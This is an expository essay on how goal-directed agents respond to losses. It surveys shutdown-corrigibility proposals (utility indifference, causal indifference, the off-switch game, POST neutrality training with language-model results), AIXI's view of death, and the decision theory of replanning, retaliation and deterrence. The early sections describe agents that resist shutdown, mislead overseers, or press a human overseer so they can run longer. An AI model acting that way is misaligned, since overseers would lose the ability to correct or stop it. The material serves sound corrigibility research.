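where V*(R, h) is the most the agent could still expect from the first reward after history h, and V(R′, h) is what it expects from the second. The correction makes up for everything the agent loses by the change and cancels anything it gains. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it. If R′ pays for clearing wreckage, the agent clears wreckage after the attack but does nothing beforehand to make that job easier.

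This formula suits a change of reward better than it suits a physical loss, because it starts from the world as it is at the moment of the change. If the attack has just destroyed the exposed equipment, the agent can expect at most 0 from the first reward, compared with 8 if the equipment was sheltered. The correction doesn't replace the missing 10 points. Before the attack, the agent therefore compares 6 for exposed equipment with 8 for sheltered equipment, like an ordinary agent, and takes shelter. To make it disregard the destruction as well, designers have to base the correction on what the agent would have earned without an attack.

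Another weakness, according to Armstrong and O'Rourke, is that the agent has no reason to preserve the correction, because deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest changing the formula slightly so that the agent would lose a little expected reward by deleting the correction.

### Compensation that depends on the agent's choice

A constant reward no longer works if the agent can influence the attack. Suppose that flying a flag would cut the chance of an attack on the exposed position from 0.4 to 0.1. If the compensation c is 0, the flag raises the agent's expected reward from 6 to 9, so the agent flies it. If c is 20, the flag lowers the expected reward from 14 to 11, so the agent leaves it down to make an attack more likely. The agent is indifferent only if c is 10, which is what it would earn without an attack. For sheltered deployment, c would have to be 8,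 so the compensation has to change with the agent's choice.

Armstrong proposed such a scheme, *utility indifference*, in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set it out for an agent that may receive an instruction to shut down. The agent has a normal reward, N, for its task and a shutdown reward, S, for shutting down properly. If the instruction comes, the agent receives S plus the difference between what it would have expected from N without the instruction and what it expects from S with it. If the instruction has probability q, the expected total is

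(1 − q) × E[N | no instruction] + q × (E[S | instruction] + E[N | no instruction] − E[S | instruction]) = E[N | no instruction].

Since q has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by making the instruction more or less likely. After the instruction, the compensation is fixed and only S depends on what the agent does, so it shuts down. If we replace the instruction with the attack, exposed deployment is worth 10 and sheltered deployment 8, whether or not the agent can influence the attack. The agent therefore deploys in the open without flying the flag.

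The compensation has to match the loss the agent expects. If the agent believes a position is worth 12 points and designers give it only 10 for losing that position to an attack, it has a reason to prevent the attack. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that designers should calculate the compensation from the agent's model of the world, even where that model is wrong.

### Agents that are unprepared, and agents that build others

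Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that leaves its off switch alone, tends to repair safety equipment that breaks, and preserves its programmers' ability to shut it down even when it creates new systems. Utility indifference gives an agent no reason to do the last two, because the agent plans only for the case in which the shutdown instruction never comes.

Suppose that after an attack the agent's second task is to report the damage, which earns 5 points. It needs a radio for this, and carrying one lowers its earnings from the first task from 10 points to 9.9. Before the attack, the agent compares 9.9 with 10 and leaves the radio behind. When the attack comes, it has reason to report the damage but can't, because it has no radio. Similarly, if the agent builds a helper program, it leaves out a stop command that would take 0.1 points' worth of effort to add and would be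 useful only after a shutdown instruction.

Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) deals with this. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent scores each plan in two imagined cases, one where somebody has prevented the event and one where somebody has made it happen, and then adds the scores. Because both cases always count equally, the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of the event, but it does gain by preparing for it. The agent takes the radio because doing so scores 9.9 + 5 = 14.9, compared with 10 + 0 = 10 without it.

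Readiness can bring back the behaviour that designers wanted to remove. Suppose an attack on the exposed position would also destroy the radio. Exposed deployment then scores at most 10, because the agent can't report afterwards. Sheltered deployment with a radio scores 7.9 + 5 = 12.9. The causally indifferent agent takes shelter, as an ordinary agent would, but does so for its second task. Designers who want an agent to be useful after a loss have to let some of the consequences of that loss affect its choices.

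Neither method makes the agent keep its overseer well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the agent happens to get a small reward for misleading the overseer, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown when it is needed. An indifferent agent misleads the overseer to get this reward, even though it has no incentive to avoid the request itself. The overseer's expected utility is then −1/4, which is worse than the 0 from shutting the agent down. Carey and Everitt propose a rule that forbids such policies by requiring the agent to obey, to ensure that the overseer asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed, and to ensure that stopping would do no harm on average. They acknowledge that the last two conditions refer to the overseer's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could build it into the agent instead.

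In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Under the definition that Carey and Everitt take from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if its decision affects the variable and the variable affects its reward. In the ordinary shutdown problem, a chain of arrows runs from the agent's first decision to the instruction, then to the shutdown and the reward. The indifference methods calculate the reward in an imagined copy of the diagram without the arrow from that decision to the instruction.

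Having no incentive to control a loss is a weaker property than disregarding it. In the deployment example, nothing the agent does affects the chance of an attack, so even the ordinary agent has no incentive to control it. The ordinary agent still takes shelter, because the attack affects its reward and shelter limits the damage. Effective disbelief also removes the attack's effect on reward, so the agent has no reason to take shelter.

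### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2017 with their off-switch game, in which the agent's goal is to satisfy its operator's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose the agent has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the operator, who knows which and will switch the agent off if the plan is bad. Carrying out the plan without letting the operator intervene is worth 0 on average, while letting the operator intervene is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent would therefore give up as much as 5 points to keep its off switch working.

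This agent lets the operator decide whether to switch it off because the decision is evidence of what the operator wants, not because it is indifferent to the outcome. It therefore defers only while it trusts that evidence. Suppose it is 90% sure that the plan is good, and the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e. Going ahead at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, while waiting for the operator is worth 9 − 10e. If the operator is wrong more than one time in ten, the agent prefers to go ahead. Carey and Everitt cite two results of this sort. Milli and colleagues found that such agents may ignore instructions from people who are not fully rational, and Carey showed in 2018 that they may also do so if they start with inaccurate beliefs. The second result is more worrying, because agents with inaccurate beliefs are the ones that most need correcting.

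Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an urgent shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's preferences would consider this, and many such agents would then want to be shut down. He thinks anyone who expects resistance in such a case must explain why the agent would be so badly confused or so unconcerned about people. This is a fair demand, but his argument assumes the agent has roughly the right values, while indifference methods are meant to work even if designers got the values wrong.

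### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent up to its shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), allows the agent to prefer one trajectory to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent prefers collecting two coins in five minutes to collecting one in the same time, but it has no preference between either of these and collecting ten coins in an hour.

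The agent's preferences between trajectories of different lengths are incomplete, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor values them equally. If it valued one coin in five minutes and two coins in five minutes each exactly as much as ten coins in an hour, it would have to value one coin and two coins equally, which it doesn't. A small bonus for one trajectory wouldn't make the agent prefer it, as it would under utility indifference, which makes two options exactly equal.

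Thornley looks for a gap because of an earlier theorem of his. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates it, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers what it expects with the button pressed will reliably try to get it pressed.

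Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality. Roughly, the agent never gives anything up to change how likely different trajectory lengths are.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Pay to make a late shutdown likelier | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |

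An ordinary agent gives up a point to change the timing of its shutdown, because 8.2 is more than 6. A neutral agent compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. Changing the timing would lower its score by one point in either case, so it leaves the timing alone.

Neutrality makes an agent disregard the end of its own operation, but it doesn't cover every loss. A neutral agent won't give up points to make a longer trajectory more likely, so it stays in the open during an attack that would end its operation if taking shelter means giving up points. But a thief who takes its tools and leaves it running lowers its score at every trajectory length. The agent then has the ordinary reason to defend the tools and may fight to keep them.

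### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward function that makes repeating the same trajectory length unprofitable. The agent goes through the same situation many times and can't tell which repetition it is in. In the i-th repetition, a coin of value c pays

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. Because of the division by m, the best long trajectory gets no more reward than the best short one. The first factor favours whichever length the agent has chosen less often. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long trajectory twice would next get 0.9 points for the best long trajectory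 or about 1.11 for the best short one. Because the agent can't keep track of its earlier choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

The first experiments used very simple agents in small grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a language model and to neural networks that learn by trial and error. A later version of the paper covers two language models.

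In the grids, agents collect coins and can lengthen a run by pressing a button that delays their shutdown. The researchers measure "usefulness" as the share of the coins available in the chosen run length that an agent collects. They measure "neutrality" by how evenly it spreads its choices over the run lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split between two. In grids not seen during training, agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, both scored 0.74 on usefulness and scored 0.75 and 0.77, respectively, on neutrality. An agent that always split its choices 79 to 21 would score about 0.75 on neutrality.

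Cullen and colleagues were surprised that these agents were also more useful in the new grids than agents with an ordinary reward, by 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C. The ordinary agents had done better in the training grids. The researchers suspect that random choices kept their agents from overfitting to the training grids.

The researchers trained the two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long trajectories. They then gave the models two sets of 500 new questions. One set resembled the training questions. In the other, the model could influence when it was shut down by accepting a lower score at each length, as in the table above. Training had included no choices of this kind.

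| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions on which paying is the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

On questions like those in training, both models came close to an even split, and they almost never chose the worse of two trajectories of the same length. The second test matters more, and its results are weaker. A neutral agent would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, but the models still give that option a probability of between a fifth and a third. But they now favour leaving the timing alone on nearly every question, which random guessing would not explain.

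In further tests, Llama became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. Neutrality doesn't require this, so the model may have learned partly to avoid the subject of shutdown. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could run for longer by influencing a human overseer. It did so 91% of the time before training and 47% after. All of these language-model results come from questions about hypothetical scores. They show that training can produce the intended pattern of choices, but they provide little evidence of how a capable agent would behave with a long task and a real chance of being shut down.

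Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. He describes a grid in which the agent has two steps but can get three more by pressing a button. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short and long trajectories, however many coins the long one offers. If the short one yields 1 coin and the long one 100, it collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Yet both get the maximum usefulness score, because that measure takes the chosen length as given. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can be useful in the everyday sense too, but the researchers have yet to test this. The objection matters most where the agent decides how long to work, because it has much less opportunity to waste a longer run when its operators decide.

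A reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents* accepts that POST alone does not stop an agent from creating helper agents that lack the property if doing so would improve its score at every length. It adds that exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and that building a capable agent without the property would be difficult. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide the attempt, so people would probably notice it.

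### When destruction is missing from the agent's model

An agent may also misjudge its own destruction because of how it represents the world, even if nobody intended this. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent will be dead and so have no next observation.

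Death adds nothing to the agent's expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if it expected death to lead to a state where its reward is always 0. Designers don't have to choose this value, but it has large effects because the agent can usually influence whether it dies.

Suppose an attack has probability 0.4 and destroys the agent itself if it is in the open. With rewards of 10 in the open and 8 in shelter, deploying in the open is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and deploying in shelter is worth 8, so the agent takes shelter. Subtracting 10 from every reward changes these rewards to 0 and −2. For an ordinary agent, the value of destruction also falls, from 0 to −10, so the open is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4 and shelter, at −2, is still better. For an agent that represents death as missing probability, destruction stays at 0, so the open is worth 0 and the agent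 stays there. Martin and colleagues prove a more extreme version for an agent of this kind that knows its environment. It avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, but seeks certain death whenever it can if rewards are always negative.

AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, which never includes its own death. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its surroundings are safe or that they carry a 10% risk of death each day. If the surroundings are dangerous, the chance of surviving 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. An agent that is still running after 30 days therefore gives the dangerous case a probability of about 0.04 and puts its risk of dying the next day at about 0.4%, even though the true risk may be 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of this risk tends to zero as it goes on surviving, whatever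 the true risk is. It may still believe that some action it has never tried would kill it.

AIXI's estimate of the odds may be wrong, whereas an agent with effective disbelief can know the odds and choose as if they were different. AIXI's error is a form of overconfidence, which also has a place in explanations of war. The error concerns only losses that end the agent's experience. An agent that controls ten drones from a safe place sees each one disappear, so it can learn from the first few losses how dangerous the route is.

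## What the agent does after losing resources, forces or allies

After a loss, an agent that maximises expected utility updates its beliefs, because the loss may be evidence about how dangerous its surroundings are. It then works out what it can still achieve with what it has left, and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility from that point on.

Suppose an agent has ten machines and two projects. Project A needs five machines and is worth 10 points, and project B needs three and is worth 6. Doing both takes eight machines and earns 16 points, so two are spare. Raiders then destroy four. With six machines, the agent can do A alone for 10 points. It can also build two more machines, which subtracts 3 points, and do both projects for 16 − 3 = 13 points, so it builds them.

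Now suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the raiders will come back and destroy the new machines before they have done any work, while the other six are out of reach. Rebuilding is then worth

0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 9.4,

which is less than 10, so the agent settles for project A. It pays 3 points for a chance of gaining 6, so it rebuilds only if the chance of another raid is below one half.

The first raid may have raised that chance to 0.6. Suppose the agent initially thought there was a one-in-three chance that it was in a dangerous area, where raiders come in 80% of weeks, and otherwise in a quiet one, where they come in 20%. The weekly chance of a raid was then 0.4. After one raid, the probability that the area is dangerous rises to two-thirds, and the chance of a raid the following week rises to 0.6. The cause of the loss affects what the agent expects to happen next. If a flood had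 destroyed the same four machines, the agent would still have had six left, but it would have learned nothing about raiders, and the chance of a raid would have stayed at 0.4. Rebuilding would have been worth 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 10.6, so it would have rebuilt.

The number of machines an agent tries to acquire can also rise and fall as its losses grow. Suppose there is no risk of further raids, but each new machine takes 2.5 points to acquire instead of 1.5.

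| Machines left | Machines it builds | Projects it then does | Points after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0 | A and B | 16 |
| 7 | 1 | A and B | 13.5 |
| 6 | 2 | A and B | 11 |
| 5 | 0 | A | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | B | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | B | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | B | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

An agent with six machines builds two more. If it has five, it builds none, because the three more it would need cost 7.5 points and project B adds only 6. With four machines it starts building again. With none it gives up, because the three machines it needs for B would cost more than B is worth. The agent wants the same two projects throughout, though an observer might think its desire for resources kept coming and going.

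Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar point about people in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arguing that whether they seek power depends on how their abilities, aims and circumstances combine. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because they are unlikely to succeed, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

This procedure describes an agent that wants its machines only for its projects. If the lost machines were spare, the agent arrives at the same plan as before. An agent designed to disregard its own resources may behave differently, since some of these designs make every action after the loss equally good.

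### Costs the agent can no longer avoid

The loss affects the agent's choice by changing what it has and what it believes. The agent doesn't count the loss against any plan, because it has happened whichever plan the agent chooses. Steele (1996) states the general principle that only avoidable costs, which must lie in the future, should count in a decision. Even if the four destroyed machines had taken 20 points' worth of work to build, the agent would still compare 10 points with 13, just as if somebody had given it the machines.

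People often let such past costs, called sunk costs, affect their decisions, for example by finishing a failing project because they have already put so much into it. An agent that follows the procedure above doesn't do this. It also has no reason to mourn its machines or chase the raiders out of anger, because its calculation assigns no value to either.

The past can still matter if the agent's goal refers to it. The Marginal Revolution blog post *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. If other people have made large sacrifices for a cause, one might prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain. Suppose the agent gets 4 extra points for completing project B because it lost machines while working on it. With a 0.6 chance of another raid, rebuilding is then worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 11, so the agent rebuilds. Its reasoning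 is sound, but it now values something besides the two projects. Whether an agent honors sunk costs therefore depends on its goal as well as how well it reasons.

Chess engines replan after each loss. Stockfish, one of the strongest, chooses a move by searching forward from the current position. Earlier moves matter only for a few rules, such as those on castling and repetition, so it makes no difference whether the engine lost its queen by mistake or gave it up on purpose. It will sacrifice a rook to reach a better position, and it won't pursue the piece that took the rook unless this helps it win.

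It is hard to take even a pawn from the chess engine Stockfish. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the engine defends its pawns without any emotion, as a result of its general ability to steer games towards a win. He accepts that somebody could build an engine that gives away pawns once it is certain to win, but says it would not be simpler to build.

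An engine whose only goal was to win would have no use for a spare pawn in a game it was certain to win. But engines usually can't search to the end of the game, so they estimate how good a position is, and an extra pawn normally improves the estimate. Some of Stockfish's tendency to hold on to material in winning positions may come from how it scores them. The comparison is also limited because a chess player sees the whole board, has no allies and can replace a lost piece only by promoting a pawn. Chess shows that an agent can defend its resources tenaciously and still give them up without regret, but we can learn little from it about when an agent would rebuild.

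### Losing information or a position

The machines in the example are interchangeable, so only the number left matters. But forces in the field often differ in where they are and what they can find out.

Suppose the agent has to send a convoy by one of two roads. One is blocked, and it is equally likely to be either. Getting through is worth 10 points, so choosing at random is worth an average of 5. The agent first sends a drone along the northern road. The drone has an 80% chance of being lost if that road is blocked and a 20% chance if it is open. If the drone comes back, its pictures show whether the road is blocked, so the convoy is sure to get through.

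If the drone doesn't come back, the probability that the northern road is blocked rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the agent sends the convoy south, which is worth 8 points. That is less than the 9 it expected when it launched the drone, but more than the 5 it would have expected without one, because the disappearance is evidence that the road is blocked. Having the drone was worth 4 points before the launch, but the drone is worth nothing for this task once it has delivered its pictures. An agent might therefore protect a scout until it has reported and then let somebody shoot it down.

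The effect of a loss depends on where it happens, because the agent may not be able to move its remaining forces. Suppose project A needs all five of its machines and is worth 10 points, project B needs all three of its machines and is worth 6, and the agent can't get more machines. If raiders destroy a machine at A and the road between the sites is open, the agent can replace it with one from B. It then gives up B and loses 6 points. If the road is closed, it has to give up A and loses 10.

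The four surviving machines at A are then useless for either project, so the agent might abandon them or use them as decoys to protect the three at B.

### Partners and copies

An ally can matter to the agent because it is useful, because it has the same goal, or because the agent has promised it something. How the agent treats an ally depends on which of these applies.

The agent treats a useful partner much like equipment. Suppose an agent with six machines borrows two from a neighbour and in return spends 1 point on protecting the neighbour's house. The extra machines let it do both projects, so it gains 6 points for the 1 it spends. If raiders destroy one of the borrowed machines, the other is not enough for project B. Unless the agent can replace the lost machine for few points, the loan no longer gives it a reason to protect the house, and it might look for a new partner. The main difference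 from equipment is that other potential partners may notice if the agent abandons its neighbour and become less willing to help, which gives it some reason to stand by a neighbour who is no longer useful.

The agent has reason to help a copy with the same goal even if the copy gives nothing in return. Suppose the agent has three machines, the copy has four, and both want the two projects done. They can currently complete only project B, for 6 points, but if the agent hands over one machine, the copy can complete A, for 10. The agent hands it over, although its two remaining machines can't complete anything. If an attack threatened both of them, the agent might also let itself be destroyed to save a copy that was better placed to finish the work.

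Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that an agent has instrumental reason to promote the survival, abilities and resources of other agents whose objectives are similar enough to its own. His examples include copies of the agent, slightly modified versions of it, and future agents in the same training process. The death of such an ally can be a serious loss even to an agent that feels no loyalty to it, because the ally would have kept working for the same outcome.

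However, an exact copy doesn't always have the same goal, so how an agent treats its copies depends on whether its goal refers to the agent itself. A copy of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible wants the same paperclips. But if an agent wants the highest number on its own scoreboard, its copy wants a high number on a different scoreboard, and the two may compete for resources.

Some social insects sacrifice themselves for relatives in a way that resembles an agent giving itself up for a copy. Worker bees and ants usually have no offspring, and help to pass on their genes by assisting the queen's reproduction. *Colobopsis explodens sp. n., model species for studies on "exploding ants"* describes an ant whose workers burst their own bodies in fights over territory, releasing a sticky, irritating fluid. According to *Appetite for self-destruction*, which covers stingless bees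 that die while biting intruders, natural selection favours suicidal defence if it increases a worker's inclusive fitness more than a safer defence would. Inclusive fitness counts the reproduction of her relatives as well as her own. A nest is worth defending because it contains the young, the reproducing insects and the food stores.

Insects that can reproduce, or are likely to do so later, take fewer risks. According to *Queens stay, workers leave*, a honeybee worker dies after stinging a mammal because her barbed sting gets stuck in its skin, while a queen's sting is smoother and can in principle be used repeatedly. Nobody has observed a queen bursting herself to defend the nest, and workers likely to take over reproduction avoid risky tasks such as defending the colony. If we think of the colony as the agent, it readily sacrifices its many workers but protects the queen, who is much harder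 to do without.

Worker bees need not understand what their sacrifice achieves, because natural selection shaped their behaviour over many generations. A planning agent can reconsider after each loss, so it would stop sacrificing its units once the sacrifice no longer helped, which we can't assume of a bee.

### Retaliation that changes what happens next

The agent in the main example had six machines and decided not to rebuild because there was a 0.6 chance of another raid. Suppose it could attack the raiders' camp at a cost of 1 point and so reduce that chance to 0.2. Attacking and rebuilding would then be worth

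0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 10 − 3 − 1 = 10.8.

This is better than 10, so the agent attacks. It would do the same to strangers who were about to raid it for the first time, so its motive isn't revenge, though the raiders might think it is. If no further raid were possible, attacking would use up a point and gain nothing, so the agent would leave the camp alone.

Retaliation can also work by giving the agent a reputation. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes a game that the economist Reinhard Selten used to examine this in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If it enters and the chain store responds peacefully, both get 2. If it enters and the chain store starts a price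 war, both get 0.

A price war therefore costs the chain store 2, but each later competitor it frightens off is worth an extra 3. Suppose the chain store fights the first seven competitors and the next nine stay out. Fighting then seems clearly worthwhile, because the store earns 9 × 5 = 45 from the first sixteen towns, while responding peacefully in all twenty would earn only 20 × 2 = 40.

Yet if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs, the chain store never fights. In the twentieth and last town, it responds peacefully because there are no later competitors to frighten. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that the chain store therefore gains nothing from a reputation for fighting in the nineteenth town, since everyone knows it will be peaceful in the twentieth. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first, so every competitor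 enters and the chain store earns 40. Selten called this a paradox because deterrence seems the more plausible outcome.

Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed in 1982 that this result changes if competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain store enjoys fighting or can't do anything else. Each price war makes this seem more likely. A competitor gets 1 by staying out and 2 × (1 − f) by entering, where f is the chance of a price war, so it stays out once f is above one half. An ordinary chain store therefore has reason to fight early on, and most competitors stay out because they expect this. Near the end, fighting is no longer worthwhile and competitors start to enter.

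In Trockel's model, the chain store can deter competitors even if they have no doubt about what it wants. It chooses its response to each competitor before it knows whether that competitor will enter. Staying out for fear of a price war is then also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. A competitor that has seen seven price wars can expect an eighth and still believe that the chain store is rational. Trockel admits that such an equilibrium isn't very plausible in a short game, but thinks it becomes more plausible as the number of towns grows.

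If an agent that has lost machines to raiders is like the chain store in game theory, which fights early rivals to deter later ones, it is most likely to retaliate early in a long task, when others are unsure what it wants. It is less likely to retaliate near the end, when it has few or no future raids left to prevent, or when everyone knows that retaliation would hurt its projects. An opponent who saw it retaliate in the first month but not in the last might wrongly conclude that it had become afraid to fight.

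### Threats that failed and promises that became expensive

The hardest case is a threat that was worth making but isn't worth carrying out. Suppose the agent would lose 6 points in a raid and another 4 by retaliating, and retaliating wouldn't prevent any later losses. If raiders expect no retaliation, the chance of a raid is 0.5 and the agent's expected loss is 0.5 × 6 = 3. If they can see that it would retaliate, the chance falls to 0.1 and the expected loss to 0.1 × 10 = 1. The agent would therefore like to be the kind that retaliates, but once a raid has happened, retaliating only raises its loss from 6 to 10.

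Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, points out that someone can want to have an intention to retaliate without wanting to act on it. The intention is useful because it deters others, and if it succeeds, the occasion to retaliate never comes. He expects real cases to be uncommon because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. His argument is mainly about morality, but the same difficulty arises for an agent that cares only about its projects.

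Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do here, and MacIntosh (2013) sets out several positions in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. On the traditional view, an action is rational only if the agent expects it to maximise utility, and an agent can rationally intend only such actions. The agent in the example therefore can't rationally retaliate or intend to, and its expected loss remains 3.

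In 1984 David Gauthier proposed that if forming an intention maximises expected utility, it is rational to form it and then to carry it out. His agent makes the threat, lowers its expected loss to 1 and retaliates if it is raided anyway. By 1994 he had changed his mind and held that an agent should carry out an intention only if doing so still leaves it better off than if it had never formed the intention. After a failed threat, retaliation leaves the agent with a loss of 10 instead of 6. On this view, carrying out the threat is therefore irrational, and so is sincerely making it.

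David Lewis (1984) argues in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that forming an intention to retaliate and retaliating are separate actions, so retaliating can be irrational even when forming the intention was rational. An agent that has really formed the intention is disposed to retaliate after a raid, and may do so even though it shouldn't.

Kavka doubts that a rational and morally good agent could form the intention to retaliate while knowing that it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. The agent might have to change itself first. MacIntosh argues that it would be rational for the agent to change its aims so that it values retaliation. Shulman similarly suggests that an agent might add retribution to its utility function. After such a change, the agent would no longer want only its original goal, and an opponent who still expected it to cut its losses would be mistaken.

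Functional decision theory gives a similar result without changing the agent's aims. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in other people's predictions of what the agent will do. In one example, the agent sees two open boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains $1 million only if a highly reliable predictor expected the agent to take the second box alone on seeing the million. An agent that follows the theory leaves the $1,000 even when it sees the million, because agents that would take both boxes usually find the second one empty.

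The same reasoning supports retaliating after a raid if raiders chose their targets by predicting how each would respond. A policy of retaliating has an expected loss of 1, compared with 3 for holding back, so the agent retaliates even if it was unlucky and got raided anyway. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as a commitment that takes no resources to make and works better the more accurately the opponent can predict the agent. If raiders can't predict the agent at all, the chance of a raid is 0.5 under either policy. Retaliating then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 3 for holding back, so the agent doesn't retaliate.

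We can't tell from an agent's goal alone which of these things it will do. We also need to know how it makes decisions and how well its opponents can predict them. The disagreement matters less if the agent can build a device that retaliates automatically after a raid, whether or not the agent still sees any point in retaliating. Lewis lists such devices among the ways to deter somebody without forming an intention. Even an agent that follows the traditional view would give up as much as 2 points in advance for a device that lowered its expected loss from 3 to 1.

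Promises to allies raise a similar problem. Suppose an ally gave the agent help worth 5 points in return for a promise of later help, which will lose the agent 3 points. An agent that follows the traditional view keeps the promise only if it expects to gain from doing so, for example because others will trust it more. If raiders have since destroyed the ally and the remaining promise is to finish the ally's work, the agent has even less reason to keep it. On Gauthier's 1994 theory, the agent keeps the promise in both cases, because doing so still leaves the agent 2 points better off than if it had never made the promise.

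MacIntosh notes that some promises work more like threats. If a promise makes it only 80% likely that the other side will help first, and the agent has to commit itself to helping either way, then one time in five the agent will have to help someone who didn't help it. In those cases it would have been better off not promising. Gauthier accepts that his later theory rules out such promises.

The agent's own losses can have the same effect on a promise that was sensible when it was made. If raiders have destroyed so many of its machines that it would now lose 7 points instead of 3 by helping the ally, keeping the promise leaves it 2 points worse off than if it had never promised. Under the 1994 theory it no longer has to help, but under the 1984 theory it still does, provided that making the promise was the best choice at the time. An ally who relies on such an agent therefore needs to know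 whether it would keep its promises after a defeat.

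## Threats and bargaining with an opponent that does not mind losses

Two sides in a dispute can usually both do better by dividing what they want than by fighting over it, because fighting uses up things that at least one of them wanted to keep. An opponent that doesn't mind its own losses can still have good reason to accept a deal, but it holds out for a larger share, and a smaller mistake about who would win is enough to prevent agreement.

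*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard version of this argument, the bargaining model of war. Two sides, A and B, disagree about how to divide a prize, such as a piece of land. The whole prize is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, measured on the same scale as the prize. A therefore expects p − cA from a fight, and B expects 1 − p − cB.

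If a peaceful deal gives A a share x, A prefers the deal to a fight when x is more than p − cA. B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers the deal when x is less than p + cB. Both sides prefer the deal to a fight when x is between these limits. This bargaining range has width cA + cB.

With p = 0.6 and cB = 0.2, the range depends on A's cost as follows.

| A's cost of fighting | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B allows | Width of the range |
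|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Fearon assumes that both costs are positive, so the second row extends his model. Peace is still possible when A loses nothing by fighting, because B wants to avoid its own losses and can give A part of what it saves. If B's cost were zero too, the range would shrink to a single point, 0.6.

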